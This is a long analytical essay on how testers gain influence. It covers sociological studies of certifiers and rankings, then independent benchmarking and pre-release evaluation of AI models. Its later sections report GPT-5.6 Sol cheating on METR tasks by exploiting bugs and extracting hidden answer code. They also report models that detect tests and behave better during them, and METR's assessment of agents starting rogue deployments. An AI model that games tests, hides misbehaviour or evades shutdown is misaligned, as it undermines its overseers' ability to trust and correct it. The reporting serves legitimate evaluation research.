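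In St Brieuc the researchers could not rely on the representatives. Later larvae mostly failed to anchor, and one Christmas Eve fishermen dredged up the young scallops their delegates had agreed to leave alone.

Underwriters Laboratories fits Callon's account fairly well. Insurers wanted fewer fires, city inspectors wanted a quick way to judge a fitting, and manufacturers wanted to sell irons. Each found it easiest to use the UL label, and none had to understand the tests or care about UL's aims. Callon's idea of mobilisation is also useful, because a tested specimen represents every later unit from the factory. Follow-up inspection keeps the specimen representative. Without enough of it, a manufacturer can change the product after testing, as PIP did when it switched its implants to another gel.

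European law required PIP to have a certificate but let it choose who issued it, so only the certificate, and no particular certifier, was an obligatory passage point. A tester that clients can easily replace has little power over them, even when the law requires a certificate. UL, by contrast, was both required and very hard to replace in the 1930s.

Callon refuses to explain success by saying that the winner was right, because people often decide who was right only after someone has won. This makes his account fair to losers, but it gives no reason to expect a careful tester to outlast a careless one, which is what people who rely on testers would most like to know.

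### Car races and reputation

Before a tester has an established position, it may have to rely on its reputation, and so may a manufacturer. Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, studied American carmakers from 1895 to 1912, when buyers had little idea which cars would break down and no organisation specialised in rating them. Newspapers, clubs and promoters held races and reliability runs instead. Rao thought victories served as credentials, giving a firm a reputation for competence that it could not easily have claimed for itself.

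Rao found that the more contests a firm had won, the less likely it was to fail. Victories did not help new companies more than firms that had moved into cars from another business, although Rao had expected them to because new companies had more to prove.

Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, rebuilt the data and found the same link between winning and survival. But firms that came second or third, or only took part, also lasted longer. Maryland Smith Research's *Early Auto Racing And Firm Survival* (2018) gives some of the figures. Of 1,176 carmakers, 72% failed during the period, and the median firm lasted two years. Among firms that raced, 35% failed, and the median firm lasted 4.5 years.

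That comparison probably overstates the benefit of racing, because a firm that closed within months had little time to enter a race. A capable firm was also more likely both to have a car worth racing and to stay in business. Goldfarb and colleagues could not separate the effects of winning, taking part and car quality. Rice Business' *A Day At The Races* concludes that just taking part counted as a victory, though it acknowledges that neither study controlled for the quality of the cars raced or of the managers. The advice to enter contests therefore goes further than the evidence. Neither study measured reputation, which was supposed to explain why racing helped firms.

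*Being Good or Being Known* (2005) distinguishes between reputation as a belief about a firm's real quality and reputation as a general impression that spreads as people hear it from one another. Among American business schools, the study found that prominence in people's minds, which depended on the choices of influential third parties, added significantly to the premium a school could command. If that holds for products, a tester gives a manufacturer something valuable just by giving it attention.

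Testers need reputations of their own, which Rao examined in a 1998 article about the split between Consumers' Research and Consumers Union over campaigning for workers. According to AcaWiki's *Caveat emptor*, a summary of the article, Consumers Union survived by giving up advocacy and came to resemble the rival it had broken away from. Rao argues that there was no technical reason for such an organisation to be an impartial tester of goods. People fought over what form it should take, and the Consumers' Research model prevailed even though Consumers Union attracted more readers.

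This account explains persuasively why the magazine stopped writing about wages. It explains the magazine's later influence less well, because that influence also depended on buying products anonymously, paying for good laboratories and being right fairly often.

### How a regulator's name became powerful

Daniel Carpenter, an American political scientist, gave reputation a larger role in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency mostly judges trials that drug companies run rather than running its own. Carpenter describes three kinds of power it holds over those companies.

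Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example to change a warning label. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. It affects companies long before any decision, because they plan their research around what they expect reviewers to want. Conceptual power is the ability to set the terms in which other people think. Drug companies, universities and foreign regulators all speak of phase 1, 2 and 3 trials, many of them in places where the agency has no authority. Private testers can also have conceptual power. Carmakers, for example, adopted the testers' phrase "five-star car" as a goal.

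Carpenter argues that these powers rest on what audiences such as Congress, doctors and drug companies believe about the agency. The best-known episode began in 1960, when the reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Carpenter found in the archives that officials were already weighing effectiveness in the 1950s, when the law clearly authorised them to judge only safety. Companies mostly complied, which is good evidence that a respected gatekeeper can demand more than the law strictly allows.

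Concern for reputation can also make a gatekeeper too cautious. A drug regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and may appear before Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good one usually never learn that it could have helped them.

It is hard to tell from this case how much influence an organization can gain from reputation without the power to veto. The American Medical Association's old drug council is a useful comparison because it could not ban anything and relied on medical journals to reject advertisements based on its judgments.

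### Rankings that deans resented

Some testers greatly influence people who do not respect them at all. In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published a study of how American law schools responded to the rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. They interviewed administrators, professors and applicants, visited schools and attended professional meetings. A later article drew on interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*.

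Espeland and Sauder's main idea is reactivity, the change in people's behaviour that comes from being measured. One of the two mechanisms they identified behind it is the self-fulfilling prophecy. At the time, 40% of a school's score came from surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate law schools. Hardly anyone knows all of the nearly 200 law schools, so many people relied on what they had heard, including the previous year's ranking. Applicants with high test scores also preferred higher-ranked schools, which raised those schools' scores the following year. A small, perhaps random difference between two schools could therefore grow into a real one.

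The other mechanism is commensuration, which means converting different qualities into numbers on a single scale. One law school may train public defenders for a rural state, while another trains lawyers for Wall Street firms. A ranking places one 48th and the other 61st. Readers can then compare them at a glance, but they no longer see that the schools have different aims.

Schools moved scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high test scores, and career offices spent more time tracing graduates who had not reported a job. Some schools also gamed the rankings by putting weaker applicants into part-time courses, whose students U.S. News did not count at first. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* reports that most educators criticise the rankings' methods and resent their influence, but cannot safely ignore them.

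Their resentment had little effect for decades. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had always ranked first, stopped giving U.S. News its data, and dozens of schools followed. The magazine ranked them anyway using public records, and the next spring Yale tied with Stanford for first place. But the magazine also reduced the weight of the reputation surveys, so the schools had some influence, though only after the most prestigious ones acted together.

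Reactivity helps to explain why carmakers pursued star ratings that few buyers may have cared about, since a manager who expects customers, rivals or the board to notice a bad rating will act on it anyway. But self-fulfilling prophecies are weaker when a rating measures a physical property. A law school that everyone believes is excellent attracts better students and may become excellent as a result, but believing that a car is safe doesn't stop its door from opening in a crash.

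### Checks that comfort

Britain audited its hospitals, schools and universities far more in the 1980s and 1990s than it had before. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that anybody had learned much from it. He argued that auditors cannot examine everything, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking itself, and the organisation responds by producing documents that are easy to audit. The resulting certificate gives people some reassurance, although a lazy audit produces the same clean certificate as a thorough one.

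Failure does not necessarily discredit auditing. After a scandal, people tend to ask for more audits because it is very difficult to show what the existing ones achieved. Power's description closely fits TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP, because the auditors reviewed procedures and not implants.

Power left open the possibility that audits change organisations. An organisation may set up a small office to satisfy the auditors and carry on as before, or the auditors' categories may gradually take over the real work, as they did at many law schools. A ranking makes it difficult for a school to carry on as before, because its rivals can always overtake it. An audit certificate takes nothing away from other organisations, so an organisation that has one can stop thinking about it. Crash ratings become more like audit certificates whenever nearly every car has five stars.

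Gujarat's pollution audits are the strongest evidence that empty checking is not inevitable. The audits had been almost entirely ritual, but false reports became much rarer after researchers gave auditors a reason to check properly by changing how they were assigned, paid and supervised.

### Tests that change their surroundings

Power argues that audits change little, and Espeland and Sauder argue that rankings change the schools they rank. Other sociologists have argued that tests also change people who are not being measured. Alexandre Mallard, who studied French consumer magazines, described in a 2007 essay how much work testers do before a comparative test begins. They have to turn ordinary use into something they can measure and decide which products count as alternatives. In doing so, they assume a reader who compares products before buying and does not simply trust a brand or a salesman.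 Someone who reads such magazines for years may become more like that reader.

Marres and Stark think sociologists have paid too much attention to whether a test's results are valid and too little to the test's consequences. Their main example starts in March 1959, when Consumer Reports told readers that milk contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance from nuclear weapons tests that collects in bone. The milk looked and tasted normal, which made it an extreme case of hidden quality. Switching brands offered no real protection because the fallout had spread so widely.

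Around the same time, a group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis asked families to post them their children's baby teeth. They received almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and more than 300,000 by 1970. In 1961 Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the survey, reported that children born in 1954 had four times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1951. A weapons test had led people whom the weapons testers had never thought of as testers to test milk and teeth. Marres and Stark describe the survey as an important step towards the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though governments had other reasons to sign, including the Cuban missile crisis the year before.

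This account is attractive because it includes people who never agreed to take part. It is less useful for predicting when a finding will matter. Many groups have collected alarming samples without affecting anyone, and a theory built mainly on cases where one test led to another will tend to leave them out.

Marres and Stark also argue that engineers increasingly test society itself. In the mid-2010s, for example, about 270,000 people downloaded a personality quiz on Facebook, which let its maker collect the profiles of tens of millions of others. Cambridge Analytica then used these profiles for political campaigns. In *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025), Marres extends the argument to street tests of automated vehicles and police trials of facial recognition. She thinks such trials turn society into a testing ground while removing what people need to judge the technology from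 the standpoint of social life. For instance, a company may report how many miles its cars drove without a collision when residents wanted to know whether their children could still cross the road alone.

The warning about who chooses the question is fair, but a street trial run by the car's maker is first-party testing. An independent tester could in principle ask the residents' question too.

In the journal issue that Marres and Stark edited, Nathan Coombs studies stress tests, in which British regulators assess whether banks could survive an imagined crisis. Far fewer banks fail than at first, which may be because they have become stronger or because they have learned how to pass. Coombs suggests judging the tests by whether they let regulators take action that they otherwise could not. By that standard, a test might be useful even if it predicts badly, although banks that noticed this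 would presumably object.

### Accuracy, position or belief

These accounts differ on what a tester could lose and still keep its influence. If influence comes from accuracy, as the economists' reputation argument implies, a tester that keeps making mistakes should lose its influence. Callon's account suggests that mistakes matter little while insurers, inspectors or regulators still send people to the same tester. For Rao, and for Espeland and Sauder, influence depends mostly on what people believe, or think others believe.

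The eBay bidders who followed Consumer Reports' mistaken car-seat ratings show that an inaccurate result can have an effect for as long as people believe it. The law deans did not believe their schools' rankings were accurate, but they responded because they thought applicants did. Credit ratings suggest that power can also come from a tester's position, and that law is not the only source of that position. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, yet the three largest agencies kept most of the market. They lost only part of their position because many investment contracts and fund rules still mention ratings.

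Rounded ratings offer a cleaner way to separate the effect of buyers' beliefs from the effect of quality. Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants, shows average scores to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, though the food is presumably about the same. The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found in 2012 that an extra half star made San Francisco restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. Researchers could similarly compare cars just above and just below the five-star cutoff, looking at both sales and how soon the maker changed the design. They would have to allow for makers who know the cutoff and aim to score just above it.

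To isolate the effect of a tester's position, a researcher could follow a tester whose methods stayed the same while its gatekeepers changed their rules. UL is an obvious candidate. Once OSHA began to recognise other laboratories, a manufacturer could satisfy the same rule with a cheaper mark. If most manufacturers kept paying more for UL's mark, they valued it for something besides access. Records of these choices may be hard to find. Researchers at Score note that social scientists have studied standards and certification at length but have largely ignored the laboratories that do the testing.

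Accuracy is the hardest to isolate, because outsiders seldom know which results were wrong. Researchers could send the same faulty product to many laboratories and track for several years whether those that missed the fault lost clients. The Gujarat experiment measured auditors' errors similarly, but it assigned auditors to plants, so it could not show whether plants would have chosen the accurate ones. Under the old system, in which plants chose their auditors, inaccurate auditors found work easily.

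## Tests of released AI models that need no permission, 2023 to 2026

Most AI companies sell access to their models, the trained programs behind services such as ChatGPT, so a tester can buy access much as Consumer Reports buys a toaster. The tester sends questions, pays for the answers and scores them. The company does not have to agree to the test or know about it. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, that outsiders who test a released model on their own may publish their results without OpenAI's approval, which database companies' DeWitt clauses forbid.

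### Where the toaster comparison ends

An AI model usually runs on the company's computers, so the company can change it overnight, which it could not do with a toaster already sold. It can also give a known tester a better version than its customers get. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, guards against this by repeating its tests through accounts that do not carry its name. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said that no company had objected, because each wants to be sure its rivals cannot cheat.

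The company can also see the questions, because they pass through its servers, and it could train its next model on any it kept. Testers therefore leave most of their questions unpublished. Artificial Analysis has released only a tenth of those in its test of factual knowledge. But even an unpublished question reaches the company once somebody uses it, so ARC Prize, another tester, calls its main question set "semi-private".

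ARC Prize can keep questions fully secret only in its yearly contest, where entrants submit programs that run without internet access. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The leading commercial models cannot take part because their makers will not hand them over.

Finally, the company can close a tester's account. This matters most to people who look for dangerous or embarrassing behaviour.

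### The testers and their funders

Artificial Analysis began as a side project in 2023. It combines the results of about ten tests into an "Intelligence Index". The firm also measures speed and price as customers experience them, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs the tests itself because companies choose flattering conditions for their own tests. According to Hill-Smith, Google once gave a Gemini model 32 worked examples per topic to get a score above GPT-4's on a standard exam. The firm earns its money from reports for businesses and private testing for AI companies, but nobody pays to appear in the public rankings. Its early investors included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025.

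Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, runs many tests of its own and combines results from dozens of tests into a single scale of ability. It also developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most of its funding comes from grants, notably from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It also does some commissioned work for companies.

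ARC Prize is a non-profit that sets puzzles that most people can solve without training but that have been hard for AI models. It relies on donations and began accepting them from the public in February 2025. Its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also run an AI research company.

Arena, a leaderboard first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, scores AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A 100-point lead means that voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now a company worth $3.1 billion.

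Much of Arena's revenue comes from the companies it ranks. Arena sells AI developers detailed evaluations of their models, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Consumer Reports also sells data to manufacturers, but it could survive on its members' subscriptions if every manufacturer cancelled. Some of Arena's investors have also invested in companies it ranks. Lightspeed owns shares in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early backer of OpenAI.

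The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices instead of testing their models, so its work is closer to an audit. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

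These grades depend more on judgment than a measured braking distance does. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the evidence comes mostly from documents that the companies published, which the institute cannot verify. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with an average of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept its old grade. Two of the 37 headings also reward cooperation with the institute itself, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against building superintelligence.

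Much of the institute's money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, was an early investor in Anthropic. Favouritism seems unlikely, because the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and several of them are severe critics of the whole industry.

This testing has become expensive. Hill-Smith recalled spending only hundreds of dollars on the first Artificial Analysis rankings. Newer models produce long chains of reasoning, and the tester pays for every step. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the expense makes testing difficult for start-ups and academic laboratories. By ARC Prize's figures, testing one OpenAI model twelve ways in September 2026 cost about $360,000.

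### One model, two scores

That test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer moves. ARC Prize calibrated the games on about 500 members of the public.

To play the games, a model needs software that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of this software. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record gets too long.

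| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI produced the 38.3% itself and published it after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the record with 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI complained that the official test threw away its model's reasoning after every move. Chollet largely accepted the complaint. He ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that any paying customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now runs both setups and publishes both scores.

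Both scores are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. The 100% is more relevant to a business that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's own features. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though those conditions can still suit one company's design better than another's.

The choice can reverse the ranking. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, apparently using each model's better score. But Fable 5.2 leads 79% to 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

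### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 a special version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick, entered by Meta, ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. The public version later ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena's rules encouraged this sort of thing. Many of them worked for Cohere, whose models LMArena ranks, and they began to investigate when a Cohere model seemed to get fewer contests than its rivals. They analysed records of 2 million contests and 243 models. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025, along with what the models said about who had made each one.

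"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, identified 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested there before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. A company could see each version's score and release the best one, while the other scores stayed private. Academic laboratories had tested no private versions.

Choosing the best of many scores gives a company an advantage even if the versions it enters are identical. If a company enters 27 copies of one model and luck in the voting typically moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Models from four other companies or laboratories could fit between those scores. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models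 between them.

The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests. Companies can use this data to train models. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

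Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It said private testing was open to everyone under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would soon remove that gain. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has just 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

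Arena was right about the size of the effect in the study's simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, and the result depends heavily on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Arena also objected that models anyone can download had 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%, but this disagreement is mostly about which models to count. The study's figure of 8.9% covers only downloadable models whose makers also publish how they built them, and its total for all downloadable models is 38.6%.

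Arena's answer on identical copies is weaker. It correctly replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that error. Willison, an independent software developer, was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address cherry-picking.

New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because a company tuned its model to voters' tastes. Arena argues that helping companies find the version people prefer is good. That is reasonable if visitors to the site want the same things as other users. But if they are unusually fond of long, cheerful answers, private testing helps companies produce models that give such answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on testers that keep part of their method hidden, warns of a similar bias towards the formats and subjects popular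 on the site.

Arena has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. In its *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025), LMArena promised a public list of retired models and marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Arena (2026) published rules in April that require a company seeking an early public score to confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release and to keep it available for 30 days. But companies can still test several versions in private and leave the losing scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

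### Who owned the mathematics problems

Epoch AI's dispute was about money and access. Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original math problems that could take a specialist hours or days, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

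Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open with its contributors. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so.

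Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. In April, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given its model more computing time or used a different selection of problems, and ARC Prize said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

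The old scores hardly matter now because models have improved so much. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. But the arrangement was unfair to OpenAI's rivals, who could not study the problems in advance. A company can benefit from studying them even without training a model on them, for instance by using them to decide which version to release. Paying for a test is also less of a problem if everyone knows who paid. The mathematicians could then have decided whether to take part, and readers could have treated the first announcement with more caution.

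### Terms of service and safe harbours

The large AI companies generally let customers publish scores, but their terms restrict other things a safety tester may need to do, such as getting around safeguards. A researcher has to ask a chatbot for help with a weapon to find out whether it will give any, and the company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish the researcher from a criminal. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

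In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two "safe harbours". Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close the researcher's account, and an independent party such as a university could vet applicants or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. Many firms already make the legal promise to people who look for security holes in ordinary software.

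Vetting is the difficult part, because a promise open to everyone would also give criminals an excuse. Researchers who find a flaw have no settled way to report it. At an October 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology blog, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when, while AI researchers mostly just write a paper.

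The same month, US copyright officials declined to exempt such research from a law against bypassing digital locks. They thought the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. Voluntary promises from companies would help, but a company can withdraw its promise after an embarrassing finding, when the researcher needs it most.

### Have scores and grades changed what companies do?

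Scores affect marketing. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, not the 62.7%. Scores also affect what companies build. Hill-Smith said that researchers aim at whatever the prominent tests measure, and gave competition mathematics as an example of a skill that models had mastered without becoming equally good at everyday work. Some of this reactivity is useful, since mathematical reasoning can help with programming.

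A leaderboard may have contributed to a large reorganisation at Meta. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its results a little, and that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved and sidelined them. Llama 4 had also disappointed many developers who tried it, so Meta might have reorganised anyway.

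There is much less evidence that safety grades have changed anything. Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure". United Nations University reported that Anthropic had the best grade in the first edition, in December 2024, with a C. Anthropic has since risen only to a C+. Meta improved from D to D+ after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But California and the European Union were introducing rules on such frameworks at the time, which gave Meta a stronger reason to publish one.

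Some companies have moved the other way. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI stopped answering the institute's survey and fell from a D to an F. The survey has still led other companies to disclose information they might not have published otherwise, including OpenAI's terms for outside testers.

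No AI company is known to have withdrawn or delayed a model because of a leaderboard score or a safety grade. This is not very surprising, since few buyers or gatekeepers insist on a good grade, and engineers cannot tell from a D for "existential safety" what to fix.

Tests that found specific flaws have had more effect. In 2023 Carlini and other researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print personal details from its training data, and OpenAI later blocked such requests. Carlini and colleagues then showed that ordinary paid access was enough to copy part of some OpenAI models, for less than $20 in the cheapest cases. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. As with the Tesla Model 3's brakes, the testers had found faults that the companies' engineers could reproduce and fix cheaply.

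## Evaluators admitted by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Once an AI model is on sale, anyone can pay to test it. But outsiders need the company's permission to test a model before its release or to find out how the company uses its strongest models internally. Since 2023, AI companies have given a small group of evaluators some of this access, largely on terms set by the companies.

### Testing before release

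METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. In March 2023, it published its first tests for AI companies, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning, made at the time, that judging GPT-4 reliably would require testing the final version and having the evaluators train the model further themselves. Without those steps, the test had the same weakness as a certificate for a sample that the factory later changes. The evaluators also had no formal agreement guaranteeing them access to the next model.

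METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between then and September 2026. The developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

Governments also began testing AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those meant for apprentices. Taxpayers funded the work, so the institutes didn't need Anthropic's fees, but they still depended on voluntary agreements for access.

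In 2025 OpenAI named five outside testers of its o3 model to the Future of Life Institute: the two government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London that tests whether models deceive their developers. The testers received early versions of o3 and the final release candidate, which was better access than testers had in 2023.

The main complaint then became a lack of time. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR expected that it could have gotten better performance from the models with more effort, so a rushed test is probably more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that isn't there.

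SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, had even less time with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. These details are public because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

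More testing time would not solve the problem of applying results to real-world use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI under human control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and may behave better during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in laboratory tests than on the road. Mallen still thought evaluators had strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

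### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on a single choice by the evaluator. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

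GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, and in one case it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
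|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This is reasonable, since a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do the work without cheating, so 11 hours may be too low. Counting the attempts as successes may make the estimate too high. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a capable model. The resulting range extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

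It nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores. The conclusion may well have been right, but OpenAI, the company under examination, had supplied those scores.

OpenAI had also required METR to sign a confidentiality agreement and to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusion at their request. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

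METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's staff could see and report crude misbehaviour, they would probably notice something worse. By the same reasoning, a later model that misbehaved less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether it behaves better or hides its misbehaviour. METR thought that telling the difference would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

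### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR carried out a broader assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) inside their own businesses. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it monitored its agents.

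METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

Unlike with some earlier reports, the companies had no right to approve this one. But each could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another withdrew, and a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to do so.

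METR disclosed other compromises. It let companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and mentioned this only where it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It said its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Consumer Reports has not needed good relationships with carmakers like Suzuki, because it can buy their cars from dealers.

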